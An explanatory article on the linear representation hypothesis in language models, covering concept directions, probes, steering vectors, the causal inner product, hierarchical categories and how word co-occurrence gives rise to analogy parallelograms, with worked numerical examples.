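# Linear concept directions in language models and how noise affects the separation of categories

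## Vectors, directions and flat boundaries inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those vectors, so that a shift along one direction makes a text more French, for example. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give typical concepts such as whether a text is in French or English, whether it is in the present or past tense, and whether the person in it is male or female. They explain that the hypothesis is useful if it holds, because people can then interpret and control a model with the ordinary operations of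 linear algebra.

### From a token to a vector and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a stored vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two parts in sequence: attention, which copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the present one, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

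h(after layer) = h(before layer) + output of the layer

A token's vector at a given layer is its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This vector is called the activation, written h. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

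The individual numbers in a vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This is one reason researchers look for meaningful directions and do not expect a single coordinate, such as the 17th, to have a meaning.

After the last layer the model rescales the activation and scores every token in its vocabulary. Each candidate token y has a second stored vector, its output vector u(y), and the score is the dot product h·u(y): multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite ways. A function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

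P(y) = exp(h·u(y)) / (sum of exp(h·u(y′)) over all tokens y′)

With only three candidates and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" (the logarithm of that ratio) equal h·(u(queen) − u(king)). At the end of the model, the choice between two words therefore depends on the activation only through its dot product with one fixed vector. The design does not guarantee that other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", give a vector pointing the same way, or that anything similar holds in the middle layers.

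Researchers can apply the same scoring step to activations from the middle layers, because these have the same number of coordinates as those from the final layer. This method is called the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses it to measure how often the right answer to a prompt already has the top score at each layer.

### Gradient descent

All the stored numbers, the weights, start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The model reads a stretch of real text, and a loss function measures how badly it predicted what came next: the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if one nudged each weight. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

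new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

and repeats this an enormous number of times on new text. Suppose the next token was "queen" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2. The step moves u(queen) towards the current activation, by an amount proportional to 0.8, and moves the output vector of every other token away from it, in proportion to the probability that the model had wrongly given to that token. It also changes the layers, so that similar text will in future produce an activation closer to u(queen). The loss contains no term for gender or royalty or truth. If directions for such things appear, they do so as a by-product of predicting tokens.

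### Two clouds and a line

Most of the geometry fits on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, that words which are not feminine formed a cloud of points around (2, 1), and that feminine words formed a second cloud around (4, 3), above and to the right. The arrow from the first centre to the second is (2, 2). This is a displacement, and the way it points, whatever its length, is the concept direction for "feminine". One formula describes the whole picture:

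h = b + a·v + noise

Here b is the offset (2, 1) that all the points share, and v is the displacement (2, 2). The attribute a is 1 for feminine words and 0 for the others. The noise is all other differences between words.

We can detect the attribute with a readout, which is a weighted sum w·h of the coordinates. With weights w = (1, 1), the readout is the sum of the two coordinates, which averages 3 in the first cloud and 7 in the second. With a threshold of 5, a word counts as feminine if its readout is above 5 and not if it is below. On the paper, the points whose coordinates add up to exactly 5 form a straight line that passes between the clouds at a right angle to w. If no point strays from its centre by more than 0.9 in either coordinate, the readout never exceeds 4.8 in the first cloud and never falls below 5.2 in the second. The line then separates the two categories without error,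 so they are linearly separable. If the points stray by up to 1.5, the clouds overlap around (3, 2), and no line can separate the points there.

With three coordinates the line becomes a plane. With 4,096 it becomes a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic stays the same. (Two categories can also be perfectly distinct and still have no flat boundary between them: think of a disc of points with a ring of other points around it.)

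The concept direction v describes how activations move when the attribute changes, while the weights w describe how a person or a later layer weighs the coordinates to detect it. The two point the same way in this drawing but needn't in general. For example, weights of (1, 0) with a threshold of 3 ignore the second coordinate and still separate the same two clouds without error. If one choice of weights and threshold separates the data, many others usually do too.

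A direction alone also does not determine which side of the boundary a point is on. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes this explicit by fixing a baseline activation and measuring another activation's signed distance from it along the direction. The reversed direction spans the same line, so which end counts as "feminine" is a convention.

### Three things that go by the name of "bias"

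The literature uses "bias" to mean the offset, the threshold or a property of training, and much of it is hard to follow if readers confuse these meanings.

The offset moves every point by the same amount. Adding (10, 0) to every activation in the drawing shifts both clouds to the right without changing the displacement between them. But the readout with weights (1, 1) rises by 10 for every point, so the threshold has to rise from 5 to 15. If it stayed at 5, every word would be classified as feminine.

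Formulas usually show the threshold with its sign reversed, as a "bias" b. In w·h + b > 0, a bias of −5 is a threshold of 5. In small networks such as those in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a negative bias also removes small amounts of noise. It pushes small readouts below zero, and a function that follows the readout replaces negative numbers with zero.

An offset and a set of thresholds both appear in a single formula for the sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. In the version in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the network first subtracts a bias vector, the offset, from the activation. It then takes its readouts and adds a second bias, which acts as a threshold for each direction. Finally, it adds the offset back when it rebuilds the activation.

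The third sense, "implicit bias", is unrelated to the other two. It is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well; "implicit preference" is a clearer name. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the best-known case, in which a single readout, with its threshold fixed at zero, is trained by gradient descent on separable data, using a loss of the kind that language models use. No finite weights bring that loss to zero, so the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points.

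If positions in the drawing are measured from the midpoint (3, 2), the threshold is zero. With both clouds filled out to their corners, the slanted line is then about 0.14 from the nearest points and the upright line 0.10. Gradient descent ends at the slanted line because its margin is wider, even though a wide margin was never specified as a goal. It gets there very slowly, since for almost all data sets the remaining error shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues show that if the threshold is trained as an additional weight, gradient descent also keeps the threshold small and so can settle on a different boundary.

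It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because developers rarely train them with plain gradient descent. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied two methods that developers do use. In the class of networks they could analyse, Adam and Muon also favour wide margins, but each uses a different measure of the size of the weights, so the solution depends on the method.

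### King, queen, man and woman

The best-known example of a concept direction predates transformers. Tomas Mikolov, Yih and Zweig noticed regular displacements among the word vectors of an early neural language model. Mikolov and three other colleagues then described the example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word vector is that of "queen". The displacement from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the displacement from "king" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. The usual explanation starts from which words occur together in text.

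*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) ran the arithmetic literally on the test set that Mikolov's group had built, which has 14 kinds of analogy. In 93 per cent of cases the nearest word was the one that the sum had started from (the "king" of the example), and in another 5 per cent it was the "woman". Studies got the expected answers because they excluded the three input words from the candidates. With that exclusion, accuracy averaged about 60 per cent in one of Linzen's word spaces and ranged from 13 to 90 per cent between kinds of analogy. For plurals, simply picking the nearest neighbour of the singular, without adding any displacement, was right 70 per cent of the time. A correct answer may therefore show only that two words lie close together. The arithmetic did beat such shortcuts in every category, sometimes by a lot and sometimes barely, so the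 displacements contain some information beyond closeness.

The same test also gave mixed results on a newer kind of model. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7b, a transformer that Meta released in 2023. They took the nearest vector among the words in each task as the answer. With raw activations, sums like Athens − Greece + China gave the right word 47 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 80 per cent when they first passed the activations through the weights of the attention components that copy word meanings, which reduces unrelated information such as spelling. They interpret this as evidence that the parallelogram was already present in the raw activations but overlaid with unrelated information, which in the drawing corresponds to a fairly regular displacement with a lot of noise.

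### How the phrase spread, and what rests on it

The name "linear representation hypothesis" is newer than the observation it describes. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found only three papers from before 2022, none about language models. The oldest, from 1976, concerns people who picture quantities along a number line. Elhage, Hume and colleagues then used the phrase in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with the king and queen arithmetic among their examples. Lee and colleagues count 2 papers for 2022, 11 for 2023, 149 for 2024 and 447 for 2025, for a total of 612 by December 2025. The phrase is not used in the same sense in all of these papers, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses instead of a single one.

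Many of these papers assume the hypothesis rather than test it, and use it to justify a linear tool. Three such tools are in wide use.

A linear probe is a readout and a threshold, separate from the model, that a researcher fits to activations with known labels. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for example, fitted a separate probe for every layer and every stage of training to find out when hidden grammatical variables became readable. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the model uses it.

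To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a concept direction to its activations while it runs and observes the output. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 example in which strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the bridge.

Dictionary methods, especially sparse autoencoders, look for directions without labeled examples. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned list that has far more entries than the activation has coordinates.

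Each tool depends on a different part of the hypothesis. A probe with a flat boundary will miss a concept whose values lie on a ring. Steering assumes that the same vector works from any starting activation. Rebuilding an activation from a dictionary assumes that concepts add up. The strength of the resulting evidence also differs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims and reserve the top for work that changes a concept inside the model and measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis fails for some model, layer or concept, results from linear tools would still stand as observations, but the reason for choosing those tools would be weaker, and a nonlinear method might have found more.

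## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

"Linear representation" refers to at least four different claims. A model can satisfy one but not another, so it matters which one an experiment tested.

### Four claims under one name

Constant displacement is the claim behind the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". If items a and b differ in one attribute and in nothing else, their activations differ by roughly the same vector, whichever pair one picks:

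h_b − h_a ≈ v

The claim of a linear readout puts no condition on individual pairs. It is enough that there are some weights w and some threshold for which

w·h > threshold

is true of the items that have the attribute and false of the others.

Additive composition is a claim about the whole activation. The activation equals the offset plus one vector for each concept in the text, multiplied by a number x for how strongly the concept is present:

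h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

The intervention claim is about the model's behaviour. Adding a multiple of v to the activation makes the attribute more likely in the output and leaves unrelated attributes as likely as they were:

P(attribute | h + c·v) rises with c, while P(unrelated attribute | h + c·v) stays constant

Additive composition implies constant displacement. When two sentences share every concept but one, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shared terms and the offset. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, checked this with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", in which they swapped one occupation for another. In ModernBERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors, the displacements for matching swaps had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. (The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way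 and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

Most of the other implications fail. If two masculine words lie at 0 and 2 on a number line and their feminine partners lie at 1 and 3, each pair differs by exactly 1, but no threshold separates the feminine words from the masculine ones. If two pairs start from the same point and have displacements of (2, 5) and (2, −5), their displacements differ, but the weights (1, 0) detect the attribute in both. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) accordingly treat the linear storage of concepts and linear access to them as separate requirements in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

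Additive composition needs some restriction, because with as many independent vectors as an activation has coordinates, some choice of the numbers x will reproduce any activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore allows only strengths of zero or more, and at most K concepts at a time. It includes a theorem about rival lists of vectors, which applies when the texts cover every combination of concepts and the rival list is efficient, meaning that neither the list nor the descriptions it gives can be shortened without lengthening the other. Under these conditions, there is some text that takes at least twice as many concepts to describe with the rival list.

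In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, conflated the idea that each concept has a single dimension with the idea that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considers the second idea much more important, and it allows concepts to have several dimensions.

A plain sum cannot record the order of its items. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would get the same activation because they contain the same three numbers. Zhang and McCoy propose that models multiply the vector for each item by a vector for its position or grammatical role, then add the results. Fitted to short subject–verb–object sentences, this formula accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in three models built to produce sentence vectors, and for more than 60 per cent in three language models, including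 Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### A readout and a displacement that point in different directions

Take the drawing with masculine words around (2, 1) and feminine words around (4, 3), and add a second attribute, plural, with a displacement of (0, 2). Without noise, four words have these positions:

| Word | Activation | Readout with weights (1, 1) | Readout with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
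| kings | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| queen | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 |
| queens | (4, 5) | 9 | 4 |

The weights (1, 1) point along the displacement for "feminine", which is (2, 2). But their readout rises with the plural too, and "kings" lands exactly on the threshold of 5 that worked before. The weights (1, 0) are perpendicular to the plural displacement, so their readout depends on gender alone. The cleanest detector of "feminine" therefore points 45 degrees away from the displacement that makes a word feminine. (Noise can separate the two directions as well, even with only one attribute.)

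Steering "kings" by adding the displacement (2, 2) gives (4, 5), which is "queens". Adding (2, 0), which points along the readout, gives (4, 3), which is "queen", so it changes the grammatical number as well as the gender. The gender readout rises from 2 to 4 in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at that readout would not notice the difference. The literature uses "the concept direction" for both the readout direction, (1, 0), and the displacement, (2, 2).

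### From the odds of two words to a readout

Park and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions and theorems for the last layer of a model. They define a concept as any factor of the output that can be changed while everything else stays the same. Each concept has counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can be varied without changing the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The contrast between English and French is not separable from the contrast between English and Russian.

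The readout comes out of the softmax formula, which gives the choice between "queen" and "king" as

log-odds = h·(u(queen) − u(king))

So far this is true of any two words, including "queen" and "carrot". The hypothesis enters with the next step, the assumption that the output differences of all gender pairs point the same way. Then u(queen) − u(king) = α·γ, where γ is one vector shared by all the pairs and α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. Substituting this gives

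log-odds = α·(h·γ)

A single readout with weights γ predicts the choice between "king" and "queen", between "man" and "woman", and between "roi" and "reine". Only the steepness α differs from pair to pair. The threshold is zero because the two words are equally likely when the log-odds are zero.

Each of the four words in the table can stand for a context that calls for that word. If we measure positions from their midpoint, (3, 3), and set γ to (1, 0) and α to 1, the "king" context is at (−1, −2). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then −1, so "queen" has a 27 per cent chance if the next word must be one of the two. Adding the displacement (2, 2) raises the log-odds to +1 and the chance to 73 per cent.

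A probe fitted to ordinary text may not recover γ. If French texts were disproportionately about men, for example, the probe could learn to predict masculinity from signs of French. The word pairs contain no such correlation, so Park and colleagues suggest regarding γ as an ideal probe.

They define the displacement separately, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must differ in how likely they make a feminine word and agree on every separable concept. If all such pairs of activations differ in one direction λ, then λ must satisfy two conditions:

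λ·γ(gender) > 0, and λ·γ(other) = 0 for every separable concept

The example meets both conditions. With (−1, 1) as the readout for the plural, the displacement (2, 2) has a dot product of 2 with (1, 0) and 0 with (−1, 1). Adding c·λ changes any log-odds by c times such a dot product, so steering with a positive c raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves the odds of "kings" against "king" unchanged.

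This guarantee covers comparisons within pairs. A word with no counterpart, such as "friend" after "He is my", can still gain or lose probability.

Park and colleagues tested the definitions on Llama-2-7b with 27 concepts, including 22 from a standard set of analogies and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they measured how well its output difference lined up with the average of the other pairs, and compared this with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up much better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish contexts from Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) has since applied the framework to further questions about languages, and requires only that the differences be approximately parallel.

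### The causal inner product

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and training leaves the coordinates open. The loss depends on activations and output vectors only through the scores h·u(y). One can therefore stretch or shear all the activations, make the compensating change to all the output vectors, and get the same probabilities as before. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the pair of changes as

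g(y) = A(u(y) − u₀) and ℓ = (A⁻¹)ᵀh

where A is any invertible matrix and u₀ any constant vector.

In the example, one such change replaces the second coordinate of every activation with the second minus the first. "King" moves to (2, −1), "queen" to (4, −1), "kings" to (2, 1) and "queens" to (4, 1), so the slanted parallelogram becomes an upright square. The displacement for "feminine" becomes (2, 0), and the one for the plural remains (0, 2). The compensating change turns the readouts into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two displacements are now perpendicular, and each readout points the same way as its displacement and gives the same value as before for every word.

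Park and colleagues give a general recipe for such coordinates. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles; the dot product is the most familiar one. A causal inner product is one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, they prove, the matrix M of this inner product converts the readout direction of every concept into its displacement direction:

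λ = M·γ

In the paper's new coordinates, the same vector gives the shared direction of the word pairs, the weights for measuring the concept and the vector for steering it. Word pairs can therefore be used in place of pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept, which are harder to find.

Computing M from a long list of concepts would be infeasible, so they use the vocabulary instead. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows M down to a family of matrices. They choose the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix (the covariance matrix is a table of how the coordinates vary together), but admit that they have no principled reason to prefer it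 to the rest of the family.

With this choice, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. Most of the exceptions were among related concepts, such as those involving verbs. Lee and colleagues caution that random vectors in so many dimensions also look nearly perpendicular. The steering results are harder to attribute to chance. For the context "Long live the", adding a small multiple of the computed gender displacement made "queen" the most likely next word, and a somewhat larger multiple pushed "king" out of the five most likely words.

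The same group has since argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that fixed, flat coordinates are not enough. They call the common practice of adding a probe's weights to the activation a type mismatch, because the weights are for measuring a concept in the activation, while steering requires a displacement. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, they used a probe this way to shift the predicted next word after "to build and" from "maintain" to "maintains". Partway through the shift, a good deal of probability went to the unrelated word "to".

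Their alternative, dual steering, first averages all the output vectors, weighting each by its current probability. It then adds the probe's weights to this average and finds the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that, if the probe is perfect, no other activation with the same readout changes the output probabilities less, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The resulting displacement varies with the context, so no constant v could produce it in every context.

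### What a change of coordinates leaves intact

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu work out which statements survive if someone redescribes every activation as

h′ = Ah + t

where A rotates, stretches or shears the space and t shifts its origin. A displacement becomes (Ah_b + t) − (Ah_a + t) = A(h_b − h_a). The shift cancels, and parallel displacements remain parallel.

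When each activation h is rewritten as Ah + t, with A invertible, a readout's weights w have to change to w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps w′·Ah equal to w·h, and its threshold has to increase by w′·t. A probe whose threshold is fixed at zero cannot adjust for the shift t, so it may separate two categories in one description of the model and fail in another that differs only in the choice of origin. In additive composition, the offset b becomes Ab + t, each direction v becomes Av, and the strengths x stay the same.

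| Statement | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Uneven stretching or shearing | Shift of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The displacements for an attribute are parallel | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| A readout with an adjustable threshold separates two categories | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| A readout with its threshold fixed at zero separates them | survives | survives | survives | fails |
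| The activation is an offset plus a weighted sum of vectors | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Two displacements are perpendicular | survives | survives | fails | survives |
| A displacement has a certain length | survives | fails | fails | survives |

Readouts and displacements follow different rules under a change of coordinates, and Yao, Li and Liu prove that in two or more dimensions no conversion from one to the other works in all coordinates. Converting between them requires choosing an inner product first, as Park and colleagues did. Many studies implicitly make this choice when they compute the cosine between a probe's weights and a steering vector. A single vector can also change roles within a study. Yao, Li and Liu cite 2024 work on how models refuse requests. The researchers added a difference between averages to activations, where its length matters, and also erased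 the direction it spans, where its length is irrelevant. Both experiments succeeded, but they support different claims.

Some of this freedom is built into the model. Its attention component compares vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. In the basic design, one can apply any invertible linear map to the keys and cancel its effect by adjusting the queries, so the angles between keys can change without changing what the model computes. There is a stronger case for treating parallel displacements as a property of the computation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

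Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao, Li and Liu accept that its angles are facts about the model people use. But they argue that anyone who attributes an angle to more than a single training run should show that it recurs in others.

### Categories without an opposite

Counterfactual word pairs work for concepts such as gender and tense, but many concepts have no such pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the falsehood of "The earth is flat" does not belong to any single word. Pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use pairs of contrasting prompts, scale the displacement within each pair to the same length and add the results. This gives a direction, but without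 the guarantees that hold for word pairs.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to attributes such as "is an animal", which has no natural opposite. They require that steering towards "animal" should not change the relative odds of different animals. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal vector than "cat", steering would favour "dog" over "cat". So in a perfect representation every animal word has the same dot product with the vector, and with a suitable origin every other word has a dot product of zero. They expect gradient descent to achieve this only approximately, with a small spread around the two values.

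The shared value gives the direction a length, making it a vector that can be added to or subtracted from others. The contrast between mammals and birds is then the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal". A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented by a shape with one corner for each value. For natural categories this shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on in higher dimensions.

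Hierarchies of concepts are represented by perpendicular directions. For example, let "animal" be the vector (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 2, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 2). Going from "animal" to "mammal" adds (0, 2, 0), and going from "mammal" to "bird" adds (0, −2, 2). Both steps are perpendicular to (2, 0, 0), so making a text more about animals does not affect the choice between mammals and birds. The theorem implies that the contrast between plants and animals is perpendicular to the contrast between mammals and birds for the same reason.

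The group tested this on Google's 2024 model Gemma-2B, with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and scored the other 30 per cent against it, with 1 being the score of a perfect member. For most noun categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the group shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. These results are good evidence that the categories have vectors. The right angles are weaker evidence of a learned hierarchy, since similar patterns can arise with random vectors.

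### Weak, strong and testable versions

None of these definitions specifies how many concepts the hypothesis covers. As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the usual wording allows two readings. The strong reading is that directions represent all the features (attributes) that a network uses, and the weak reading is that they represent some of them. One clear counterexample refutes the strong reading, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle.

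The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some concepts have directions, so a concept without one doesn't contradict it. Finding directions for particular concepts doesn't establish a general result either, because a direction for gender in one model is no evidence of a direction for truth, or for gender in a later model. Studies can also use the same label for different things. One study of "gender" looks at turning "king" into "queen", and another at bias in sentences about nurses. Even so, Lee and colleagues find that most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on the weak version.

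One proposal is to replace the general claim that models represent concepts linearly with a separate claim for each case, naming the model, layer, feature and dataset. Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In 2023 researchers probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

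Researchers making the claim also have to state whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that some readout recovers the feature from the activations, with an average error over the dataset below a stated tolerance. Use means that a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. Probes can establish formation, but showing use requires an intervention. A testable claim about formation might be that, at layer 15 of a given model, a readout distinguishes true from false statements about cities with less than 5 per cent error. A single experiment could refute this claim. However, this definition of formation covers only the readout claim, so the pairs with displacements of (2, 5) and (2, −5) would satisfy it even though they have no constant displacement.

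Park and colleagues derive their theorems from the formula for next-word probabilities, so the theorems apply only to the last layer. But in experiments, probes tend to be most accurate and steering most effective in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

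## How attribute directions arise from which words occur together

The oldest explanation for why training produces parallel displacements is that words that share an attribute occur near similar words in the text, so vectors that record which words occur together end up arranged by attribute. Almost all the exact results concern static word vectors like those of Mikolov's group, in which "king" has the same vector in every sentence.

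### The company of "ice" and "steam"

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted how often words occur near "ice" and near "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" is related to both and "fashion" to neither, and their ice-to-steam ratios were close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). Taking the ratio therefore keeps what distinguishes ice from steam and roughly cancels everything else.

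Their method, also called GloVe, fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts, with an adjustment for how common each word is. The logarithm turns a ratio of counts into a difference of dot products:

v(solid)·(v(ice) − v(steam)) ≈ ln 8.9 ≈ 2.2

GloVe keeps a second set of vectors for words in the role of neighbour, and v(solid) comes from that set. Suppose that, for every neighbouring word, the ratio of its probability near "queen" to its probability near "king" equals the same ratio for "woman" and "man". Then the displacements from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with every neighbour's vector, so in practice they are equal and the four words form a parallelogram. It remains to explain why the ratios should agree.

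### A vocabulary built from attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the matching ratios from a simplified vocabulary. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as feminine, royal or plural, each either +1 or −1. At first, all 2ᵈ possible combinations exist as words. The main assumption is that each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor. If both values of an attribute are equally common, this factor is 1 + s when the two words agree on it and 1 − s when they differ. The number s, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's signal strength.

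Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i,j) the probability that i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. The quantity of interest is

M(i,j) = P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j)) = (1 ± s₁)(1 ± s₂)…(1 ± s_d)

with a plus for each attribute on which the words agree. M is 1 for words that have nothing to do with each other, above 1 for words that occur together more often than chance, and below 1 for words that avoid each other. Its logarithm is known as the pointwise mutual information.

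If the attributes feminine (f) and royal (r) both have s = 0.5, a feminine word is 1.5/0.5 = 3 times as likely to occur near "queen" as near "king". The ratio is also 3 for "woman" and "man", because the attributes act independently, so the factor for royalty is the same for both words in each pair and cancels.

M has only three different values in this example. It is 2.25 if two words agree on both attributes, 0.75 if they agree on one and 0.25 if they agree on neither. The logarithms are 0.81, −0.29 and −1.39, which are evenly spaced, so a sum reproduces them:

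ln M(i,j) = −0.29 + γ·fᵢfⱼ + γ·rᵢrⱼ, where γ = ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55

We can ignore the constant −0.29 because it is the same for every pair and cannot help tell words apart. Giving each word the vector (√γ·f, √γ·r) reproduces the other two terms, since the dot product of two such vectors is exactly γ·fᵢfⱼ + γ·rᵢrⱼ. These vectors put the four words at the corners of a square.

Without the logarithm, the product of the two factors has to be multiplied out, and this leaves an extra term:

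M(i,j) = (1 + 0.5·fᵢfⱼ)(1 + 0.5·rᵢrⱼ) = 1 + 0.5·fᵢfⱼ + 0.5·rᵢrⱼ + 0.25·(fᵢrᵢ)(fⱼrⱼ)

The vectors that reproduce M need a fourth coordinate, 0.5·f·r, which depends on the product of the attributes. (It records whether exactly one of the two attributes is present, a signal known as the exclusive-or.)

| Word | f | r | Vector from ln M | Vector from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 | (−0.74, −0.74) | (1, −0.71, −0.71, 0.5) |
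| woman | 1 | −1 | (0.74, −0.74) | (1, 0.71, −0.71, −0.5) |
| king | −1 | 1 | (−0.74, 0.74) | (1, −0.71, 0.71, −0.5) |
| queen | 1 | 1 | (0.74, 0.74) | (1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.5) |

In the vectors from ln M, the displacement for "feminine" is (1.48, 0) for both pairs. In the vectors from M, it is (0, 1.41, 0, −1) from "man" to "woman" and (0, 1.41, 0, 1) from "king" to "queen", and the cosine between these two displacements is only 0.33. The sum king − man + woman is (1, 0.71, 0.71, −1.5), which is 2 from "queen" but only 1.73 from "king" and from "woman". The arithmetic would therefore fail to return "queen" unless one excluded the input words, as the studies that Linzen criticised did. Weaker attributes bring the two displacements closer to parallel, with a cosine of 0.82 at s = 0.1.

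Multiplying out by hand works for two attributes, and an eigendecomposition does the same for larger tables. It splits a symmetric table into a sum of patterns, each with one number per word (the eigenvector) and an overall strength (the eigenvalue). Keeping the K strongest patterns gives word vectors with K coordinates. The patterns in M are the constant, the two attributes and their product, with strengths of 4, 2, 2 and 1. Vectors with three coordinates leave out only the product, so they form an exact parallelogram. With the fourth coordinate included, the parallelogram is no longer exact.

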